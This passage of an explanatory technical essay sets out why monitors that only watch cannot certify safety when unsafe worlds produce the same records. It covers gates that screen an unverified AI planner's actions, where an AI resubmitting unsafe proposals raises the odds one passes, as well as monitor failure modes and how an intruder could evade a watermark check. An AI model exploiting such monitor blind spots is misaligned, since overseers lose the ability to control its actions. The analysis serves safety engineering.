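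Ibeling and Icard also prove a version of the theorem about whether anyone could confirm that a system is one of the exceptions. They show that statistics can't verify any assumption strong enough to let researchers infer counterfactuals from experiments in general. This holds even if the researchers know the order in which events occur. Similarly, no number of harmless cases can show that an action never causes harm, because even 100,000 in a row would be unsurprising if the true rate of harm were one in a million.

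### Which question does a safety proof need to answer?

Most safety proofs require only average effects. Whether a policy meets a limit on the probability of an accident depends on how often accidents would happen under that policy, not on which accidents another policy would have prevented.

The average effects of the fallback need particular care, because the proof relies on the fallback once the world model has turned out to be wrong. Suppose a plant's records show that 95 per cent of emergency shutdowns went smoothly. If experienced operators started those shutdowns after noticing sounds or vibrations that no sensor records, they may have acted earlier than an automatic monitor would. Shutdowns started by the monitor could then go smoothly less often.

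Individual counterfactuals matter when the specification defines harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened, as *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) does. Roughly, an action harms someone to the extent that they end up worse off than they would have been under a default action. Unlike a count of deaths, this definition distinguishes a patient whom a treatment killed from one who would have died anyway.

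Suppose a plant has an emergency vent, and 30 per cent of incidents end in an injury whether operators open the vent or leave it closed. Either choice satisfies a specification that allows injuries in up to 30 per cent of incidents. Another specification might set a 5 per cent limit on the share of incidents in which opening the vent causes an injury that leaving it closed would have prevented. The true share could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent, and further experiments on the average effects wouldn't narrow that range.

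Average effects can sometimes settle whether even this kind of specification is met. If opening the vent led to injuries in 4 per cent of incidents, it could cause avoidable injuries in at most 4 per cent, so the limit would be met. If opening the vent led to injuries in 40 per cent of incidents and keeping it closed led to injuries in 30 per cent, opening it would cause avoidable injuries in at least 10 per cent, so the limit would be broken.

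Between these extremes, the engineers need either an assumption about how the two outcomes are related or a different specification. They could limit the average number of injuries, which they can check by experiment. But the average would be the same for a vent that makes no difference to anyone and one that protects 30 people but injures 30 others who would have been safe.

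## How much can a monitor certify by watching alone?

A better monitor would not have caught the seized backup pump before the main pump failed, or the thinning pipe before it burst. A short argument shows why, and it applies to every monitor that only watches, regardless of its statistical methods or computing power.

### Why the alarm is equally likely in both worlds

Let M be the world model behind the safety proof, and let M′ be an unsafe world that is observationally equivalent to it. The argument has three steps:

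1. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends only on the record and, if the monitor makes random choices, on chance. Each possible record r therefore has a fixed probability f(r) of setting off the alarm.
2. Because M and M′ are observationally equivalent, each record has the same probability P(r) under both.
3. The overall probability of an alarm is the sum of P(r) × f(r) over all records. Every term is the same under M and M′, so the totals are equal.

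Under M, that total is the false-alarm rate α, so the probability of an alarm in the unsafe world is also α.

Suppose 1,000 plants, all with running main pumps, use monitors with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. About 50 monitors will raise an alarm whether all the backups work or all have seized. An engineer who investigates one of these alarms is no more likely to find a seized backup than if she picked a plant at random. Lowering the rate to 1 per cent would reduce the expected number of alarms to 10 in both cases.

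The second step is true by definition, so a critic would have to reject the first. That step can fail, for example if an operator notices rust on the backup's casing and presses the alarm button. But then the operator's eyes are a sensor, and the engineers should have included them in the set O when they worked out which models were equivalent.

A monitor that reports a level of risk instead of sounding an alarm has the same problem. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) compares such monitors with an "ideal monitor" and calls a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. It notes that even the ideal monitor can get the risk wrong, because of the mismatch between the system and what the monitor observes. Suppose one in twenty plants has a seized backup, and a monitor uses that rate to calculate the risk without error. While the main pump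 runs, the monitor reports a yearly accident risk of 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or about 0.0005, at every plant. That is right on average, but about 20 times too low for a plant with a seized backup and 50 times too high for one with a sound backup.

### Tests that can stop at any time

The betting monitor checks its wealth after every observation for as long as the plant runs, so watching for longer doesn't avoid the argument either.

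Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) describe a general class of such tests in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop watching, based only on what has happened so far. An *e-process* for a model is a nonnegative running score whose expected value under that model is at most 1 at every stopping time. The gambler's wealth is an example, since no rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable on average.

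Ville's inequality follows from stopping when the score first reaches 1/α. If the score reached that level with probability greater than α, the expected score on stopping would be greater than α × 1/α = 1, which the definition rules out.

If a monitor runs an e-process for M in the equivalent world M′, the score at stopping has the same distribution as in M, because the score and the stopping rule both depend only on the record. Its expected value is therefore at most 1 in M′ too, and the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.01, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, as long as the two worlds remain equivalent.

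To test Model A against world B, the gambler's best bet is the one that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. For each reading, this bet multiplies her wealth by the reading's probability in world B divided by its probability under Model A. That ratio stays at 1 while the main pump runs, so even with this bet she ends each day with exactly the money she started with.

A monitor that tests a set of models is weaker than one that tests a single model. *Betting on Bets* (2026) notes that for some sets, no single useful betting game is fair under every model. Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process for a set as the gambler's lowest wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each model. The alarm sounds only when the gambler is far ahead in every game. If the real world is equivalent to even one model in the set, the alarm probability is at most α. Adding models to the set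 as a precaution against one error can therefore prevent the monitor from detecting others.

A tighter alarm threshold doesn't help a monitor detect equivalent worlds. The threshold 1/α is somewhat conservative, mainly because wealth moves in jumps and usually overshoots it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds, especially for engineers who commit in advance to a last day of monitoring. These can trigger an earlier alarm for an error that affects the readings, but they still keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, so the probability of an alarm in an equivalent world is also at most α.

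### When the models are only nearly equivalent

Over a fixed number of years, Model A and world B are only nearly equivalent, but the argument still gives a limit. If the monitor makes no random choices, "the monitor raises an alarm" is a recordable event, and its probabilities in the two worlds can differ by at most the total variation distance δ. A monitor that does make random choices amounts to picking one of several non-random monitors by lot, so the same limit applies to the average. Hence:

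probability of detecting the unsafe world ≤ α + δ

Over ten years at the plant, δ is about 0.096, so a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has at most a 0.146 probability of detecting the seized backup in that time.

One monitor reaches that limit. It raises an alarm whenever the main pump stops and the backup doesn't start, which happens with probability 0.096 in world B. This rule uses only about 0.0001 of the allowed false-alarm rate. The monitor uses the rest for alarms at random times, which add about 0.05 to the probability of an alarm. The random alarms are unrelated to the backup, and the others sound when the core is already losing its cooling, because the first informative observation is the accident itself.

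| Period | Accident has happened in world B | Highest possible detection probability | Highest possible probability of an alarm before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| 10 years | 0.096 | 0.146 | 0.05 |
| 50 years | 0.395 | 0.445 | 0.05 |

Detection improves over the decades only because accidents become more likely. The last column never rises above α, since the records are equivalent until the main pump fails.

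Monitoring many plants can reveal the fault sooner than monitoring one, but only after one of them has an accident. If 100 plants share the fault and each has a 1% chance of a main pump failure in a year, the probability of at least one failure that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Operators of the other 99 plants can then learn from the resulting accident. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 could have warned the operators of Three Mile Island in this way.

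The limit also covers errors that affect every reading very slightly. For readings with independent, normally distributed noise, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give a formula that in the simplest case reads:

δ ≤ ½ × √n × (shift in each reading ÷ standard deviation of the noise)

Suppose the wall of the coolant pipe is 5 mm thinner than the model says, which shifts each temperature reading by 0.0005 degrees, and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. After ten years of daily readings, the number of readings n is 3,650, so δ is at most ½ × √n × 0.005, or about 0.15. A monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would then detect the thin wall with probability at most 0.20. Doubling the bound on δ takes four times as many readings. Even these figures are optimistic in practice, because a constant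 thermometer error of 0.0005 degrees would look exactly the same as the thin wall.

### Gates that admit or refuse actions

Some monitors decide whether to allow an action. In the systems that Wan and colleagues study, an unverified AI or planner proposes actions, and a gate admits or refuses each one. If the gate refuses, a certified fallback takes over. Their theorem concerns an action that is safe in one possible world and unsafe in another:

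risk + refusal + δ ≥ 1

"Risk" is the probability that the gate admits something unsafe in the unsafe world. "Refusal" is the probability that it refuses the action in the safe world, where the action would have done no harm. As before, δ is the total variation distance between the two worlds' records, now including any random numbers the gate uses. The proof is short:

1. In the unsafe world, the gate admits the action with probability at most the risk, because admitting it is a mistake there.
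2. In the safe world, the gate admits the action with probability 1 − refusal.
3. The gate decides from the record and chance, so these two probabilities differ by at most δ.
4. Therefore 1 − refusal ≤ risk + δ, and rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose the gate at the cooling plant must allow or refuse an eleventh year of operation after the first ten. Another year is safe under Model A but carries a hundred times the permitted risk in world B. With δ = 0.096 and a tolerated risk of 0.001, the probability of refusal must be at least 1 − 0.001 − 0.096 = 0.903, so the gate has to shut down at least 90 per cent of plants whose backups are sound.

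The best such gate approves a plant if its main pump has failed and the backup took over, and otherwise nearly always refuses. It refuses nearly all plants whose main pumps have never failed, because there is no evidence that their backups work. If the owners require the gate to approve 99 per cent of sound plants, it will also approve a plant with a seized backup with probability at least 0.99 − 0.096, or about 0.89.

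In their theorem, Wan and colleagues require the gate to limit the risk that the whole set of admitted actions contains any unsafe one, because that risk grows as an AI submits more unsafe proposals. Suppose a gate tests each proposal separately and admits 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If its errors are independent and an AI submits ten unsafe proposals, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. With fifty, the probability is 0.92. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile, since planners routinely try again after a refusal.

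The paper is still a draft, but this theorem doesn't depend on the rest of it, and readers can check the four steps themselves.

### Look-alike histories

The idea behind the theorem is much older. Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems*, studied machines whose behaviour is a sequence of events, some of which a supervisor can't observe. Two sequences "look alike" if deleting the unobservable events makes them identical. They call a specification observable only if look-alike sequences never require conflicting decisions, such as permitting an event after one sequence and forbidding the same event after the other.

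*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) restates the main result that a supervisor can enforce exactly the specified behaviour without getting stuck if and only if the specification is observable and controllable. Controllable means, roughly, that the supervisor never has to prevent an event it has no power over.

The plant fails the first condition. In two possible histories the main pump runs for ten years, but in the second the backup also seizes in year three. The histories are identical once "backup seizes" is deleted, so a supervisor has to allow an eleventh year after both or after neither. The specification allows it after the first and forbids it after the second, so no supervisor can enforce the specification exactly.

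Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the δ = 0 case of their theorem is a statistical version of this condition, and they do not claim to have originated the idea. Their theorem adds error rates in place of "impossible" and covers worlds that a gate can partly tell apart. This matters for safety engineering because specifications usually tolerate a small probability of failure.

### Adaptive, random and self-correcting monitors

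The argument applies to adaptive monitors as well as fixed rules. An adaptive monitor changes which patterns it looks for as data arrive, but those changes depend on the record, so the whole procedure still gives each record a fixed alarm probability. The argument no longer applies if the monitor changes what the system does, such as by starting the backup pump, because this changes the policy. Wan and colleagues cover this case by taking δ for the most informative policy available. If δ = 0 even for that policy, no amount of probing helps.

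Random choices don't help either, since f(r) already allows for them. They would help only if the random numbers depended on the state of the backup pump, in which case the random-number generator would be a sensor.

A monitor might also look at signals inside the AI system, such as disagreement between copies of its world model. The software calculates these signals from the readings, the trained network and random numbers, so if a network trained in the same way receives the same readings in both worlds, its internal signals have the same distribution in both. The exception is a system that receives readings the monitor doesn't record. Its internal signals could then reveal something new, but recording them amounts to adding a sensor.

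Internal signals can even miss an error that is plain in the readings. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated car journeys, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing safety filter measured disagreement among an ensemble of predictors trained for the same task. The disagreement stayed below the filter's threshold until the car crashed, because the predictors all made the same mistake. Another filter checked whether its safety estimates were consistent with one another. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the estimates all came from the same faulty model.

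High disagreement can still be a good reason for caution, even if it doesn't show which world is real. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model in a simulated task where a robot arm had to avoid knocking over a vase. The ensemble filter had the lowest failure rate, but it often stalled the arm before the task was finished. The theorem by Wan and colleagues has a similar tradeoff between risk and refusal.

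### Correcting the model from its errors

Cao and Bansal's filter uses prediction errors to correct for a faulty model during operation. At each step, the world model predicts its next internal state, and an encoder then infers the actual state from the new camera image and the prediction. The prediction error is the distance between the predicted and inferred states. The filter collects these errors and takes a high quantile, a value that most of them don't exceed. It then evaluates the proposed action using the worst state within that distance of the next prediction, so larger errors make it more cautious.

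The method works well on errors that affect the readings. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. The team also tested it on recorded runs of a real robot arm whose task was to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters.

If every prediction is accurate, however, the errors and their quantile are zero. The filter then evaluates only the predicted state, so its worst-case safety estimate is the same as the original model's, including any mistake about the backup pump.

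Accurate predictions can make matters worse. The filter starts with the largest radius it allows, because it has little data, and shrinks the radius as good predictions accumulate. At the plant, ten years of accurate temperatures would cause such a filter to shrink its radius, although none of those temperatures depends on the backup. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. They do prove a statistical guarantee, but it limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the system is unsafe.

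### How verified monitors treat unmeasured quantities

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows how to derive monitors with a mathematical proof that passing the check implies safety, even when sensors are imprecise. These proofs are consistent with the limit on what a monitor can certify by watching alone because they rely on an assumption about the sensors that the monitor doesn't establish.

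In their method, engineers prove before operation that the controller preserves a safety condition for *all* true values within a distance Δ of the measured value. During operation, the monitor checks whether, according to the model, *some* true value near the last measurement could have led to a true value near the next one. If not, the monitor hands control to the fallback. The proof assumes that the sensor works and is never off by more than Δ.

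In one of their examples, an aircraft avoids another that flies at a constant but imperfectly measured speed. Each reading can be off by up to Δ = 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings accepts both steps, because each is 0.15. Yet no constant speed fits all three readings, because the first requires a speed of at most 0.60 and the third at least 0.70.

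Slow drift can therefore get past the simple monitor. Mitsch and Platzer prove that over n steps the true value can stray from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1), which is 2.2 after ten steps in this example. They also give a better monitor, which carries forward the range of values consistent with all the readings so far. The range is 0.40 to 0.60 after the first reading and 0.55 to 0.60 after the second. After the third it is empty, so the alarm sounds. This improvement was possible because the readings already contained the evidence.

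The monitor's check always passes for a quantity that no sensor measures and no reading depends on. For example, any series of coolant temperatures is consistent with every pipe wall thickness, so the monitor can't rule any thickness out. The proof done beforehand must therefore cover every thickness the pipe might have.

Adding a gauge introduces the assumption about Δ. Suppose the gauge is accurate to within 0.5 mm, but a technician attaches it where the wall is 2 mm thicker than elsewhere. The readings will decline smoothly, as the model predicts, and the monitor will accept them. The theorem remains correct, but its assumption is false for the thinnest part of the pipe, and nothing in the record shows this.

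Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee for the future covers behaviour that fits the model, so it doesn't cover a backup pump that fails to start. They also explain that a late alarm is less useful in a physical system than in ordinary software, because a program can stop when it detects a violation and try something else, but a car can't undo a collision. Their monitors therefore check conditions that have to hold well before an accident, such as keeping a safe stopping distance. With the existing sensors, a monitor has no such early condition to check for the seized backup pump.

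### What the limit leaves open

The alarm probabilities are equal whenever two worlds are equivalent, including when both are safe, so the limit is not evidence that a particular system is dangerous or that its world model is wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that engineers can also make a partly observed system safe by design, for instance by allowing only actions that are safe in every world the monitor can't rule out. Their theorem shows only that a monitor can't use the record to determine during operation whether the system is safe.

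The limit is no reason to remove monitors. If an error changes the readings a great deal, δ is close to 1, so the limit of α + δ barely restricts what a monitor can detect. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) tested a monitor that compares a world model's predictions over the next 16 steps with what then happens. When they increased gravity by 50 per cent, a simulated walking figure kept falling over, and each fall coincided with a rise in the prediction error. When they tripled the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow, the average error more than doubled.

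Some of the changes were impossible to tell from noise in the average error, though often at least one individual variable showed a clear difference. A monitor that tracks each variable separately could catch more of these changes. Careful design and more data can also help a monitor detect such errors in time when it would otherwise miss them.

Engineers can also report monitoring results more precisely. *Runtime Verification* (2026), lecture notes on checking systems as they run, says that a monitor may raise an alarm, confirm that the system meets its specification, or reach no conclusion because it observes only part of the system for a limited time. After ten years without an alarm, the plant's monitor could report that the main pump's temperature, flow and current match the model, but it would have to report "inconclusive" for the backup pump.

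## Can new sensors or deliberate tests tell the models apart?

The cooling plant's operators could press the backup pump's start button and find out in a minute whether it has seized. Two models are equivalent only for a particular policy and set of sensors, so an active test can tell them apart by changing the policy or the sensors.

A permitted action or sensor can help tell a safe model from an unsafe one if the records it produces have different probabilities under the two models. The total variation distance δ between the two probability distributions must be above zero, and close to 1 for a single test to be decisive. For a test start of the backup, δ between Model A and world B is 0.999.

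One successful start rules out world B, but not every unsafe model. The plant meets its limit only if the backup starts with probability at least 0.99, and a pump that starts nine times in ten would probably pass a single test. If the starts are independent, rejecting every probability below 0.99 at the 95 per cent confidence level takes 299 successes in a row. Monthly testing would take about 25 years, although records from similar pumps elsewhere could shorten that.

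### Proof tests

Engineers have long tested equipment on a schedule to find hidden failures. Such a test is called a proof test in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control equipment, and in IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry. In *Proof Testing*, Green and Bell (2017) cite the IEC 61511 definition, in which the test is meant to detect dangerous hidden failures so that the system can be repaired to its original condition, or close to it.

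Suppose the backup pump works after each test and repair, and seizes at a rate of λ per year. The probability that it has seized t years later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is roughly λt when λt is small. If tests are T years apart, this probability rises from zero to about λT between tests, so its average, which engineers call the average unavailability, is about λT/2. The table uses λ = 0.01 and ignores other reasons the backup might not start.

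| Time between tests | Average unavailability of the backup | Accident, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |
| 1 year | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 2 years | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 20 years | 0.09 | 0.0009 |

Testing every two years just meets the specification's limit of 0.0001 on average. But shortly before each test, the probability that the backup has seized is 0.02, which makes the risk twice the limit. To match Model A's figure of 0.001 for that probability, the operators would have to test about every ten weeks.

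The tests also have to come much more often than real emergencies, or an emergency will probably reveal the failure first. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that the yearly rate of demands on the equipment, multiplied by the years between tests, should be far below 1. With yearly tests and a main pump that fails about once a century, the product is 0.01.

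Test records can supply the value of λ for the formula. In an example from Green and Bell, 750 identical devices have 14 dangerous failures in ten years, which gives a rate of 14/7,500, or about 0.0019 per device per year. They say engineers would generally revise the rate in their calculations only if the observed rate were higher.

### Tests that miss failures, and tests that cause them

The formula assumes that a proof test reveals every hidden failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption "overly optimistic for many applications", partly because upsetting a process to test its protection is often impractical or dangerous.

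HSE illustrates the effect with invented figures for a valve that has to close in an emergency. The valve develops hidden failures at a total rate of 0.016 a year. Operators can test it fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years, so its average unavailability is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. They then add a partial test every three months, which moves the valve without closing it completely. This reveals failures that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year but misses the other 0.007, which include the valve not closing fully. The average unavailability becomes:

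0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 ≈ 0.015

Running the partial test every hour would lower this only to 0.014. At the cooling plant, a one-minute test start would show that the backup turns, but not that it can cool the reactor for three days. Models that differ only in the untested part of the job all stay in the identified set.

Tests are often incomplete for good reasons. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* tells inspectors that testing some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, would destroy them, and that testing others would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material. Green and Bell add that a test may miss failures because it isn't run under normal process conditions.

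A realistic test can also damage the equipment. Nuclear plants used to test their emergency diesel generators with "cold fast starts", which bring a cold engine up to speed as quickly as an emergency would require. In 1984, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that these tests were wearing the engines out early and asked plants, in *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability*, how they would reduce the number of cold fast starts. A later NRC guide eliminated these tests. The gentler tests that replaced them cause less wear but provide less direct evidence about a cold start in an emergency.

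Suppose each test of the backup pump has a probability c of damaging it without anyone noticing. The damage stays hidden until the next test, so the average unavailability is about c + λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. More frequent testing cannot bring it below c. Tests may also take the pump out of service. If each test does so for a day, unavailability is about 0.008 with yearly testing and 0.033 with monthly testing, and it is lowest when tests are about nine months apart.

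Parts added to make safety equipment testable can also disable it. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the tank had a level gauge and an independent switch that was meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge stuck. The switch had a test lever, and *CAST Analysis Of The Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) lists the supplier's requirement that technicians put a padlock back on the switch after testing to hold the lever in place. According to Human Factors 101, the supplier had not explained to the installer or the site operator why the padlock mattered, so nobody fitted it and the switch could not work.

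### Adding a small signal to the commands

Control engineers can also test a system continuously while it runs. They can use these tests to detect a replay attack, in which an intruder records a plant's normal sensor readings and later feeds them to the control room to hide interference with the plant.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence in which the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes how the monitor then checks whether the plant responds to this "watermark" as expected from its dynamics. In a replay attack, the monitor receives an old recording, which contains the response to earlier random numbers instead of the current ones. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) states that the prediction errors are uncorrelated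 with the watermark in normal operation and correlated with it during a replay.

Suppose random noise moves the coolant temperature by about 1 degree between readings and the watermark moves it by about 0.2. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a monitor needs roughly 300 readings to detect a replay with probability 0.95. Halving the watermark raises this to about 1,100. A stronger watermark detects a replay sooner but disturbs the plant more. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, give a method for choosing the best compromise, even when engineers have to estimate the plant's parameters during operation.

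A watermark can't expose every disturbance. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) identifies the disturbances that no monitor can detect in a linear system. It covers accidental faults, such as leaks and pump failures, as well as attacks. A disturbance is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without it, from a different starting state. This happens exactly when the disturbance excites only the system's *zero dynamics*, which are internal movements that leave every reading at zero.

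Suppose a plant stores coolant in two tanks and measures only their total volume. A faulty valve lets coolant run from the first tank to the second. The total doesn't change, so no monitor can detect the flow before the first tank runs dry. The operators might pump extra coolant into the first tank as a test, but the total would rise by the amount they added whether or not the valve was faulty.

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that no signal added to a linear system can reveal a disturbance that has no effect on the readings without it. Each reading is the sum of the response to the signal and the effect of the disturbance, so adding the signal doesn't change the disturbance's effect. In a companion paper, they design monitors that catch every detectable attack in their model, so a better monitor would not help with the rest.

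A watermark catches replays because the intruder replaces the live readings, including the response to the watermark. A more capable intruder could keep the live readings and subtract only the effect of their own interference. The response to the watermark would remain intact, and the monitor would detect nothing.

Test starts are also useful despite the theorem. A seized backup doesn't affect the readings while it is idle, but when someone tries to start it, the flow doesn't rise as it should, and the flow sensor shows this at once.

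### Inputs that vary enough

Engineers can also use a deliberate signal to learn how a system responds to commands. In the earlier heater example of bursting, power u produced a temperature of g × u + d, with true values g = 2 and d = 0. While the controller held the power at 10, the readings determined only the sum 10g + d.

If the controller instead alternates between powers of 9 and 11, the temperature alternates between 18 and 22. The difference of 4 degrees equals 2g, so g is 2 and d is 0. Engineers can check in advance whether an input will work by calculating its information matrix, which for this heater contains the average of u², the average of u (twice) and 1:

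| Power | Information matrix | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | (100, 10; 10, 1) | 0 |
| Alternating 9 and 11 | (101, 10; 10, 1) | 1 |

A determinant of zero means that some combination of g and d has no effect on the readings. An input is *persistently exciting* if it keeps the determinant well away from zero over every stretch of some fixed length, which lets the controller keep all its estimates up to date.

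Larger changes in power give a more precise estimate of g but make the temperature less steady. Suppose each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. With powers of 9 and 11, the temperature swings 2 degrees either side of its target, and 100 readings give an estimate of g with a standard error of 0.05. With powers of 9.9 and 10.1, the swings shrink to 0.2 degrees, but the standard error grows to 0.5, which is too large to tell a g of 2 from a g of 1.5.

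Engineers can also choose a test that distinguishes the two models they are considering and still be unable to certify an action. Suppose they want to run the heater at a power of 20, where the temperature must stay below 45 degrees. They believe that g is 2 and d is 0, which predicts 40 degrees. The rival model, in which g is 2.5 and d is 0, predicts 50. They test at a power of 10, where the first model predicts 20 degrees and the rival predicts 25. The thermometer reads 20, so they reject the rival. But a g of 3 and a d of −10 would also give 20 degrees at a power of 10, and would give 50 at a power of 20.

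Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, prove that when tests leave some combination of the unknown quantities unmeasured, more readings typically make the engineers more certain which of two chosen worlds is real but never allow them to certify the action. One of the paper's examples has two kinds of probe. The plan that best separates a chosen pair of worlds uses only the first kind and can never certify the action, while the best plan for certifying it devotes about 63 per cent of the testing to the first kind and 37 per cent to the second.

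The result assumes a linear approximation and no outside limits on the unmeasured combination. If the heater's engineers knew from other evidence that d was between −4 and 4, they could conclude from the same reading of 20 degrees that the temperature would be between 36 and 44 degrees at a power of 20, so they could certify the heater.

### Choosing tests by what the decision needs

Engineers rarely need to know everything about a system's hidden state. In *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask how much testing is needed to answer one question about that state. Their observer starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". It chooses tests one at a time, then gives a label or abstains. Its designers set limits on how often it may give a wrong label and how often it may abstain.

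Suppose the backup pump may be sound, seized, cut off from its power supply or blocked by a closed valve. One test start is enough to tell whether the plant has a working backup, because the last three possibilities all mean that it doesn't. The observer needs further tests to decide which repair crew to send. When the tests have no random error, Zhang and Xu find the cheapest plan by working backwards. For each possible test, they add its cost to the worst-case cost of the tests that would still be needed after it, and they choose the test with the lowest total.

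When tests have random error, the expected cost of reaching a decision is provably at least the information the decision requires divided by the most information any test provides per unit of cost. This bound can be used to compare adding a new sensor with waiting for more readings. In an earlier example, a pipe wall 5 mm thinner than in the model shifts each temperature reading by 0.0005 degrees, against noise of 0.1 degrees. If the observer may be wrong in 5 per cent of cases and abstain in 5 per cent, it needs at least 190,000 readings on average, or more than 500 years of daily readings. An ultrasonic gauge with a standard error of 0.5 mm provides about four million times as much information per reading, so the bound allows a decision after one measurement. The infrared camera on the robot arm was valuable for the same reason.

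In Zhang and Xu's benchmark of 2,000 operations, their observer identified the correct state in 1,999 and abstained in the other. The tests they describe use Boolean models and randomly generated automata, in which the list of hypotheses and their behaviour are known in advance, although their abstract refers to high-dimensional physical systems. They say that the method does not address unmodelled process faults. For example, the guarantee would not cover a seized backup pump if nobody had put "seized" on the list of hypotheses for that pump.

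If two hypotheses have different labels but produce the same records under every policy, no testing plan can meet reasonable limits on both errors and abstentions. Wan and colleagues show that, in linear systems with normally distributed noise, if no single permitted input can distinguish two hypotheses, choosing tests adaptively can't either.

### When the test could cause the accident

It matters what the operators are permitted to do, because the most informative test may be the most dangerous. To learn whether emergency cooling works at 340 degrees, they could heat the coolant to 340 degrees. If the engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the coolant boils out of control before it gets that hot, this one test would carry as much risk of the accident as the specification allows over 500 years.

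The operators could raise the temperature one degree at a time and stop at the first bubbles. This is safer only if a warning sign appears while they can still reverse the problem, which is another assumption about states the plant has never entered.

Starting the backup pump while the main pump runs is safe but doesn't test the automatic switch from the main pump to the backup. Stopping the main pump tests everything, but in world B it also stops the cooling, and the operators would have to hope that the main pump restarted.

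The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 happened during a test of an emergency power supply. Hong Kong Observatory's *The Chernobyl accident* explains that the operators wanted to know whether the turbine could power the reactor's cooling as it slowed down, until the emergency generator started. An earlier test had been inconclusive. OECD NEA's *Chernobyl* reports that the people in charge regarded the new test as essentially a matter for the non-nuclear part of the plant and did not coordinate properly with those responsible for the reactor's safety. The plan included shutting off the emergency core cooling system, although the agency thinks this did not greatly affect what followed. Operators also bypassed other safety systems, and the reactor had serious design defects.

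The operators had a less dangerous way to get much of the same information. IChemE notes that they could have shut down the reactor and measured the electricity from the slowing turbine, but the plan was to run the test live. The accident is therefore a poor argument against testing emergency equipment, but it does show that a test is a new policy that may take a plant into unfamiliar states, and so needs its own safety case.

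### Replicas, simulators and past cases

When a test is too dangerous or would destroy the equipment, engineers can test something similar instead. They might set off ten powder canisters from a batch and infer how the others would perform. This works only if the substitute resembles the original in the respect that is in doubt. Testing a new pump of the same make can show that the design is sound, but not whether the plant's own backup pump has rusted after standing idle for years in a damp building.

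The same applies to a simulator. If its programmers based it on Model A, its backup pump will start 999 times in 1,000, and a million simulated emergencies will only reproduce that assumption. The simulations of Ariane 5's flight missed the fatal error for a similar reason. A simulator is more useful for working out the consequences of facts established elsewhere. For example, engineers can use one to calculate what happens to the core if the backup delivers only half its flow.

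Tests also can't determine individual counterfactuals, such as whether grease would have saved a particular dry seal. A technician could try both methods in turn on a reusable item, but this would answer the question only if the first trial left the item unchanged and every other hidden condition stayed the same. The two results alone can't establish that.

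## Can a proof hold for every model the data allow?

Engineers who can't find out which model in the identified set is true can try to prove safety for all of them. It then makes no difference whether the backup pump has seized, as long as the policy they choose is safe either way. The figure they certify for a policy π is the largest violation probability under any model M in the identified set:

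certified figure for π = max over M of P_M(violation under π)

If the true model is in the set, the true probability of a violation is at most this figure. But a single bad model can determine the figure, no matter how implausible the engineers think it is.

### One policy for every model

The engineers need a single policy that is safe under every model the data allow, because if each model had its own safe policy, they wouldn't know which one to follow. *Data informativity* (2019) states the corresponding problem in control theory, which is to find one controller that works for every system that could have produced the data. The data may be enough to find such a controller even when they aren't enough to identify the system.

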